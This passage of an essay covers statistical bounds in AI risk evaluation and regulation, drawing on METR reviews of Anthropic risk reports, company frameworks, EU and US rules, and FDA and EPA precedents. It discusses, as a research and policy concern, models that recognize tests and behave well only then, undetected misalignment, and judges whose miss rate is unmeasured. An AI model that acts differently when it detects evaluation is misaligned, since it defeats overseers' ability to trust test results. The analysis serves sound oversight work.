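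METR still concluded that the model was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Because the tests had not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, METR based this judgment partly on other evidence. The results fit the trend from earlier models, and Anthropic provided a little supporting information. The model sometimes misread detailed instructions on the harder tasks, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR added that a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

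For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access and could read the model's reasoning. It ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text for the system card. Reporting the length of access is useful because readers can compare it with the months that an attacker or the developer's own staff might spend on the same model, but they can't tell from it how much performance the testers missed.

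OpenAI described its own alignment testing two days before this was written, on December 3, 2026.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the work into fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and internal use, and adversarial audits that search for new problems. It discusses whether the fixed tests match real use and whether models recognize them as tests. This division helps because each method needs its own kind of bound. Random samples of internal traffic can be used to estimate the failure rate for that traffic, but an audit that finds nothing is informative only if the auditors would probably have found an existing fault.

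### What "low" risk means

Anthropic's main conclusions about misalignment are verbal. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, set out the argument as a series of claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment which Anthropic hasn't detected, and which affects a model's behavior everywhere, is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims each give a weaker verdict:

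| Evidence | Chance of undetected pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | unlikely |
| Experiments with deliberately adversarial training | somewhat unlikely |
| The training these particular models received | somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | unlikely |

Several weaker arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share the same flaw. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each of four pieces of evidence shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of four. One piece alone would leave a 20% chance of misalignment, and four independent pieces would leave about 0.4%. But if a misaligned model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test would produce all four, they would hardly lower the chance of that kind of misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that evaluation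 awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also gave known chemical and biological weapons a worse risk rating after disclosing a gap in a safety classifier that it had overlooked for eleven months. A confidence interval computed from the classifier's test results would not have accounted for such a gap. The August report rated the risk from automated research "low", although models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests.

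In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the "low" rating was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

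A clean result from a judge whose sensitivity nobody has measured has the same problem. If the methods would have produced a "low" rating for a more dangerous model too, the rating is poor evidence of low risk. The reviewers' agreement also depends on what the models couldn't do in July 2026, so the grounds for it weaken as capabilities improve, even if the evidence about alignment stays the same.

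Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Evaluation awareness had also been a problem earlier in the year, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was over how sensitive the alignment assessment was, given that the model might recognize tests.

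### A survey and a factor of two

METR has also judged a developer's conclusion probably right but the published evidence for it inadequate. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) objected to the use of a staff survey as evidence, citing the small sample, coarse answer options, question framing and earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

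In a small survey, one missing answer can change the upper bound. Suppose a company asks 16 employees whether a model could replace a researcher, and 15 say no while one skips the question. If the employees are treated as a random sample, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share who would say yes is 17% if the missing answer counts as a no, 18% if the company leaves it out, and 26% if it would have been a yes. All three figures are bounds on employees' opinions, which may be wrong.

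METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of outside evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR also pointed out that models could speed up research substantially before they could do all of it, a possibility the report's argument did not cover.

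By August, that possibility was the main issue. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

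METR was right that the public wording made an estimate barely under two read like an upper bound of two, even though Anthropic's own uncertainty extended past two. Publishing the estimate with a range would have taken one more line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had extensive access to private data for this review, and Anthropic could redact non-public information. METR could disclose whether important redactions had occurred, but outside readers still can't recalculate the estimate.

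### Uncertainty in company frameworks

In its Preparedness Framework (2025), OpenAI calls any one-time test of a frontier model's capabilities "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. OpenAI says it will account for this uncertainty in its assessments but gives no formula for doing so, so two evaluators could follow the framework, get the same score and apply very different margins.

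Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set a numerical safety margin. It called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The tests were meant to give warning when a model was still at least a sixfold increase below the dangerous level. If effective compute grew fourfold between tests, a factor of 1.5 would remain to cover whatever the tests had missed. That looks too small, since most of the techniques in the survey by Davidson and colleagues were each equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute.

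In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It also called for early-warning tests with an adequate "safety buffer", but didn't specify how large the buffer should be. Both companies have since rewritten their policies. A margin in training compute helps with planning the next test, but an evaluator then has to convert it into points on a test score, and that conversion is uncertain.

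*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's got the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. On risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers thresholds and margins, the median was 17%. Even a company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve would have scored only 39% on that part, the lowest such figure of the four parts.

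All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. This limits the value of better statistics, because a reader told that a failure rate is at most 0.5% still can't tell whether the company considers 0.5% too high. The assessment recommends stating a tolerance as a probability and severity of harm, then setting thresholds with a safety margin because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly.

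The scores measure written commitments and involve subjective judgment. A company may do more or less in practice than its framework promises, and vague promises make it hard for outsiders to tell which. Phrases like "may consider" leave companies free to decide later. The assessment also found revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

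The Code's safety and security chapter comes closer to requiring bounds than any of the American laws. Signatories must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for uncertainty in the assessment, and the Code's examples are weak elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. It must also allow for capabilities improving after the test and for people getting around safeguards. A developer could account for historical accuracy by recording how far off its earlier forecasts were, as with the margins for deployment forecasts.

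The appendix on evaluations requires scientific rigor, including results that others can reproduce and that carry over to conditions outside the test. Elicitation must be at least state of the art. Testers must try to minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse it. This last requirement uses the same idea as Redwood Research's stand-in for the adversary, although the Code doesn't require proof that the stand-in is at least as capable as the adversary.

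The Code allows a developer to express a risk either as a range of probabilities and a range of damage or as a word such as "moderate". It sets no confidence level and no minimum size for the safety margin. Developers send their full model reports to the EU's AI Office but need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary, so the AI Office may receive intervals that the public never sees.

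### California, New York and NIST

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't mention confidence intervals, numbers of runs or elicitation effort. A summary that says only "low risk" could satisfy the reporting duty if it isn't materially false or misleading. That rule has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

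The law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A promise to report a 95% upper bound is easier for the state to check than a vague promise to "consider uncertainty", so the law may discourage companies from making precise statistical commitments.

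New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Those records would have included much of what a reader needs to calculate a bound, but the bill didn't require anyone to calculate one.

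NIST gives the most specific American advice, which is voluntary. Its draft guide to automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, was released for public comment in early 2026 and advises evaluators to quantify statistical uncertainty. AI 800-3 covers the statistics in more depth, including how to generalize beyond a test's own questions. Evaluators cannot use either document to turn a benchmark score into an upper bound on what a model could do with better elicitation.

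NIST's advice could still gain some legal force through California's SB 53, which requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks. If a developer wrote NIST's recommendations on uncertainty into its framework as a firm commitment, later publishing scores without uncertainty estimates could violate that framework.

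## How a regulator can act on an interval

A regulator who sets a limit on a model's misbehavior rate can compare it with the developer's interval and get one of three outcomes. If the whole interval is below the limit, the model is cleared. If the whole interval is above it, the model has exceeded the limit. If the limit falls inside the interval, the result is undetermined. Suppose the limit is 1% and four developers report their tests, with one-sided 95% bounds:

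| Failures | Observed rate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% | 5.8% | undetermined |
| 0 of 500 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | cleared |
| 4 of 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.9% | cleared |
| 20 of 1,000 | 2% | 1.3% | 2.9% | exceeded |

Four failures in 1,000 runs are good evidence that a model is under the limit, but 50 runs without a failure don't rule out a failure rate of 5%. A regulator who compared only the observed rates would rank 0 of 50 ahead of 4 of 1,000, and level with 0 of 500.

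In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that an authority set an acceptable failure rate, and the range of inputs it applies to, before testing begins. The authority would then certify a system only if the upper bound on its failure rate is at or below that limit. The developer can work out in advance how many runs this will take. Levy and Perl compare the choice of rate to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some people will still die in accidents at legal speeds. Engineers can't derive the acceptable rate from test data, so Levy and Perl want the authority to choose it publicly and give its reasons.

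### Who has to prove what

The undetermined outcome, where the limit falls within the interval, is the hardest to deal with, and what happens then depends on who bears the burden of proof. The regulator has to prove that the model is unsafe if it can act only when the lower bound is above the limit, whereas the developer has to prove that the model is safe if it can release it only when the upper bound is below the limit.

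These rules give developers opposite reasons for choosing the size of a test. The table shows how two models would fare under a 1% limit:

| Runs | Chance that the regulator can act against a model with a 3% failure rate | Chance that a developer can clear a model with a 0.2% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19% | 0% |
| 299 | 79% | 55% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 95% |

If the regulator bears the burden of proof, a developer with an unsafe model does best by testing it as little as possible. If the developer bears it, 50 runs are never enough to clear a model, and a developer with a safe model improves its chances by testing more. Developers usually decide how much to test, so it makes sense to put the burden on them.

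For capability tests, this rule must also account for weak elicitation, which lowers the upper bound. Otherwise, a developer could pass by running a poorly elicited test many times, since more runs narrow the interval. The regulator can prevent this by adding a safety margin to the score and letting the developer reduce the margin only with evidence of strong elicitation, such as results from positive controls.

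Apollo Research (2024) wrote that evaluators had no principled way to measure how hard they had tried and no way to put an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research nevertheless proposed that evaluators forecast the range of capabilities a model might show, for example if someone spent a million dollars on elicitation four years later. They would treat the model differently if the forecast's 95% upper bound crossed a specified level. Hobbhahn thinks evaluators can't give a strict guarantee against all future elicitation, but could make useful forecasts by studying how capability grows with elicitation effort and how wrong their past forecasts were.

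The choice of bound would have mattered for Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR put between 5.3 and 66 hours. If that interval were the forecast and the specified level were 24 hours, Hobbhahn's rule would require action, but a rule that waited for the lower bound to pass 24 hours would not.

### The cost of each mistake

A 95% bound is a convention, and nothing about AI makes 5% the right chance of error. Kaur derives the evidence required from the costs of the two possible mistakes. The loss ratio L is the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Releasing the model is the better choice if:

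P(unsafe) × cost of unsafe release ≤ P(safe) × cost of needless delay

Dividing both sides by P(safe) and by the cost of an unsafe release shows that the odds that the model is unsafe must be at most 1/L. Those odds equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the result shifts them. So the test has to produce:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

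Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as costly as a needless delay and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The likelihood ratio then has to be 1/100 or lower. If an unsafe model fails in 1% of runs and a safe one in 0.5%, that takes 915 clean runs. The table extends the calculation to other loss ratios and rarer failures, always with even odds and a safe model that fails half as often:

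| Loss ratio | Unsafe rate 1% | Unsafe rate 0.1% | Unsafe rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 458 runs | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 10,000 | 1,829 | 18,407 | about 184,000 |

Raising the loss ratio from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of runs needed, because the strength of the evidence grows exponentially with the number of clean runs. Lowering the failure rate considered unsafe by a factor of ten requires ten times as many runs. A regulator and a developer who disagree by a factor of 100 about costs may therefore be closer on how many runs to require than two who disagree by a factor of ten about which failure rate is unsafe.

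The prior odds affect the number of runs needed in the same way as the loss ratio. If the regulator starts with a 10% probability that the model is unsafe instead of 50%, the number falls from 915 to 478.

A regulator can also use the formula to find the trade-off between unsafe releases and needless delays that an existing rule implies. A 95% upper bound of 1% requires 299 clean runs. With even odds and the same two failure rates, releasing a model after 299 clean runs makes sense only if an unsafe release is at most about 4.5 times as bad as a needless delay. Few people would accept that ratio for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

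Developers and regulators will usually want different loss ratios, because the developer bears most of the losses from a delay, while other people bear much of the harm from an unsafe release. Kaur's reporting template has a field for the loss ratio and the prior odds, so others can at least see and dispute both choices.

### When a bad product is worth submitting

A fixed error rate also affects which products companies submit. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, give the example of a company that knows its drug doesn't work. A trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, the company expects to lose $5 million by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million. Cutting the error rate to 0.5% turns that gain into an expected loss of $5 million.

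Such submissions can leave most approved products bad even when the test works as designed. If there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and the test passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones, 56% of approved drugs will be ineffective. The 5% error rate limits how many of the ineffective drugs pass, but the share of approved drugs that are ineffective also depends on how many ineffective drugs are submitted.

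The incentive is stronger for AI because test runs are cheap. At $10 a run, 299 runs cost about $3,000. A developer whose model misbehaves in exactly 1% of runs has a 5% chance of passing, so if release is worth $1 billion, taking the test is worth about $50 million on average. Requiring about 1,130 clean runs would remove the expected profit, because the chance of passing would fall to about 1 in 88,000. But a model with a failure rate of 0.2% would then pass only about 10% of the time, so a regulator would do better to require a larger test and tolerate a few failures. Either requirement fails if a developer can discard a failed test and try again, so the regulator has to count every attempt.

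Bates and colleagues propose capping the profit a company can make from approval, with a higher cap for stronger evidence. If a trial costs $10 million and a bad product passes 5% of the time, a company can't expect to profit from submitting a product it knows is bad when the cap is $200 million. An AI regulator could similarly limit the number of users and raise the limit as the developer's upper bound falls. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026), the regulator likewise uses a trial's outcome to decide how widely a company may market a treatment.

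Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, study a regulator who can only approve or reject. In their model, the standard of evidence affects both whether companies apply and what they report. The regulator can calculate a critical threshold, and on either side of it, changing the standard moves the regulator's errors in a predictable direction. Hossain and colleagues checked the model against public data on drug approvals.

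In the example from Bates and colleagues, the company knows how good its product is. But AI developers often don't know their model's failure rate, so fewer of them can deliberately submit a bad model. They still know more than the regulator, because they have seen every internal test and can choose which version to submit.

### Limits on heart risk and on doses

Drug regulators have already used upper confidence bounds to decide what a company must do next. As Mezher (2020) recounts in *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*, a 2007 analysis raised concerns that the widely used diabetes drug Avandia might cause heart attacks. The US Food and Drug Administration responded with new guidance. The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) asked companies to calculate a risk ratio, the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients on a new drug divided by the rate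 in a control group. The next step depended on the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval:

| Upper limit of the risk ratio | What the guidance recommended |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | More data, if necessary from a large safety trial, before applying for approval |
| 1.3 to 1.8 | Approval possible, generally with a trial afterwards to show that the limit is below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | Generally no heart trial after approval |

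Splitting the requirement in two let companies sell a drug while they collected most of the evidence. If a drug has no effect on heart risk, a company comparing two groups of equal size needs about 122 heart events for a 90% chance of getting the upper limit below 1.8, and about 611 for the same chance of getting it below 1.3. An AI regulator could treat undetermined results the same way, by allowing a limited release with monitoring and setting a deadline for the developer to narrow the interval.

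In the guidance, the FDA also warned against looking only at the upper limit. It said an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper limit was below 1.8. The lower limit would then be about 1.25, so the company would have good evidence that its drug raises heart risk. For an AI model, a lower bound far above the rate of existing models should prompt the same concern even if the upper bound is acceptable.

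By 2020, none of the heart trials completed in response to the guidance had found an increased risk of events caused by reduced blood flow, and some had found a lower risk. The FDA's draft *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the 1.8 and 1.3 limits and asked for minimum amounts of testing instead. Companies would need at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug, with at least 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years. They would also need at least 600 patients with heart disease, 600 over the age of 65 and 500 with moderate or severe kidney disease.

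A minimum test size still implies a bound. By the rule of three, if a side effect never occurs in 4,000 patient-years, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about one case per 1,300 patient-years. The minimum numbers of older and sicker patients help support the assumption that the trial results will transfer to everyday use, since such people will take the drug once it is on sale.

The limits served a purpose despite the withdrawal, because they led to the trials that gave the FDA grounds to relax them. An AI regulator could also relax a limit after many clean results, but more cautiously, because new models often have abilities that earlier ones lacked.

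Toxicology provides a precedent for replacing a rule that rewarded small tests. Regulators traditionally started from the highest dose at which a study found no significant harm. A study with few animals is less likely to detect harm, so it tends to produce a higher "harmless" dose. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) notes that when none of the animals at a dose show harm, the upper limit on the true rate of harm is 31% for 10 animals, 17% for 20 and 7% for 50. In simulations and reanalyses, doses that met the traditional standard harmed about 5% to 20% more animals than no dose.

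The EPA now prefers to fit a curve to the results at all doses. An assessor chooses a level of harm, such as 10% extra risk, estimates the dose that causes it, and uses the lower one-sided 95% limit on that dose as the starting point. A larger study usually narrows the interval and raises the lower limit. A company that wants regulators to permit more exposure to its chemical therefore has a reason to run a better study.

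The assessor reduces the dose further using uncertainty factors, which allow for differences between animals and people, variation among people, and gaps in the data. This keeps statistical error separate from judgments about whether animal results apply to people. Regulators could do the same for AI by using a confidence bound on the test result and stating a separate margin for weak elicitation or differences between testing and real use. The EPA still recommends central estimates for comparing chemicals, and point estimates are similarly useful for ranking AI models tested in the same way.

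### Stacked assumptions

A claim about behavior in use usually combines several bounds. Suppose an automated judge flags none of 1,000 test runs, and the developer makes three statements, each at 95% confidence:

- The judge would flag at most 0.3% of runs like these.
- The judge catches at least 80% of failures.
- No kind of input is more than 2.5 times as common in use as in the tests.

Together they put the failure rate in use at no more than 0.3% / 0.8 × 2.5, or about 0.9%, which is below a limit of 1%. But as with the three intervals for a judge's errors, three 95% statements guarantee only 85% confidence in the combined result. Even if the errors were independent, the confidence would be only about 86% (0.95³).

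Making each of the three statements at about 98.3% confidence restores 95% confidence in the final claim, but it raises the bound on the flag rate to 0.41%. That change alone raises the combined bound to about 1.3%, and the other two figures would also get worse. The model goes from cleared to undetermined, so a regulator should specify the confidence level for the final claim, not for each part.

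The calculation also depends on untested assumptions, such as that the model fails on each kind of input as often in use as in tests, and that it behaves no better when it recognizes a test. The 85% is correct only if these assumptions are true, and the calculation does not include the probability that they are.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulation require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. For tests of existing models, they list three:

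- Evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous tasks they stand for.
- Evaluators have brought out the model's full capabilities.

They list seven more assumptions behind forecasts about future models, including that warning signs will appear well before the danger does. Under their proposal, development would halt if a test showed unacceptable danger or if the developer couldn't adequately justify its assumptions. Developers could withhold details that would give attackers new ideas.

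Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify several of the assumptions about models acting on their own, so applying their rule strictly would stop much of today's development. They accept that consequence, but a regulator who doesn't can still use the list of assumptions by asking how much wider the interval becomes without each one.

The developer would publish a set of nested intervals, starting with all its assumptions and dropping one at a time. Here is the set for the example above, supposing also that the model recognized 100 of the 1,000 runs as tests. The lower bound is zero throughout:

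| Assumption dropped | What replaces it | Upper bound on failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.3% |
| The judge misses nothing | It catches at least 80% of failures | 0.4% |
| Inputs in use match the tests | No kind is more than 2.5 times as common in use | 0.9% |
| Recognizing a test makes no difference | Any of the 100 recognized runs could have been a failure | 26% |
| Test results carry over to use | Nothing | 100% |

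The regulator can see that clearing the model depends on what it would have done in those 100 runs if it had not recognized them as tests. If more realistic reruns of the same inputs were all clean and the model recognized none of them, the bound would return to about 0.9%.

The regulator could base its decision on the interval that relies only on assumptions the outside reviewers have accepted. An assumption the developer can't justify would then widen the interval instead of automatically stopping the release. A developer could also put its weakest assumption last and draw attention to the narrow intervals above it, so the regulator should either set the order of the rows itself or ask for the effect of dropping each assumption alone.

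### Objections to regulating by bounds

Many intervals that reflect the real uncertainty will be too wide to settle a regulator's decision. Sometimes more testing can easily narrow them. The developer with 50 clean runs needs only 249 more clean runs to lower its upper bound to 1%. When the width comes from a doubtful assumption, the regulator at least knows what to investigate and can limit the release in the meantime. A point estimate would make the decision look easier without adding any information.

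That reply doesn't work for very rare catastrophes. Kaur calculates that with 100,000 runs, a clean result can't halve the odds that a model is unsafe if the worrying failure rate is below about 1 in 72,000. A regulator who insisted on an upper bound of one in a million from ordinary testing would in effect ban every model. For such harms, Kaur recommends that developers say that clean results can't settle the question and state what other evidence they rely on. The regulator then has to judge that evidence without a confidence level.

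The word "certified" can also give people more confidence than the proof supports. Levy and Perl describe how their method would certify a proof-of-concept automatic braking system with a failure rate of one in a billion. They calculate the margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that works poorly for rare events. At 99% confidence, a margin of one in a billion would require about 2.3 billion billion test images, even if the system never failed. The exact binomial bound would require about 4.6 billion images.

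Their method also assumes that a model's confidence scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical adjustment. The scores often failed a check of this assumption when researchers added random typos to language models' inputs. In one comparison, the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact results, but the formal guarantee does not apply if the assumption fails. Levy and Perl warn against relying too heavily on such certificates, and point out that a badly chosen range of inputs would lead a developer to comply with a flawed measure instead of making the system safe.

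The best remedy is to put the conditions in the certificate. "At most 1% of requests like these, at 95% confidence, for this version" is harder to misread than "certified safe". Levy and Perl would also require a new certificate after any material update. Anyone who repeats the test on the same terms can confirm or overturn an existing certificate. Some readers will still remember only the word "certified", so a regulator might do better to avoid it.

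Developers can also choose favorable assumptions, such as a low prior chance of danger, a small safety margin or a convenient set of comparison models. A regulator can limit this by setting cautious defaults and letting developers depart from them only with supporting data. The EPA already does this for cancer risks at low doses, where assessors use a default method unless they have enough data to model the risk directly. Defaults can be wrong, but they are the same for everyone and a developer can't adjust them after seeing its results. Outside reviewers also need access to the developer's private data to check its assumptions.

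Small developers may struggle with the cost. The runs themselves are often affordable, since 1,000 runs at $10 each cost $10,000. Skilled red teams, positive controls and human checks of the judge's decisions cost far more, and a small company has fewer users to spread those costs over. Governments could help by providing shared tests and reference models. A developer that makes minor changes to an existing model could also reuse some of the original evidence after checking that it still applies.

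In the model from Bates and colleagues, the cost of the trial discourages companies from submitting bad products, and subsidies weaken that deterrent. A regulator who makes testing cheaper should then demand stronger evidence or limit the initial release. A limited release also helps small developers, because the regulator can accept weaker evidence when there are fewer uses. A 1% failure rate means about 10 failures in 1,000 uses but 10 million in a billion. This works for failures whose harm adds up gradually. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the size of the company is no reason to accept weaker evidence.
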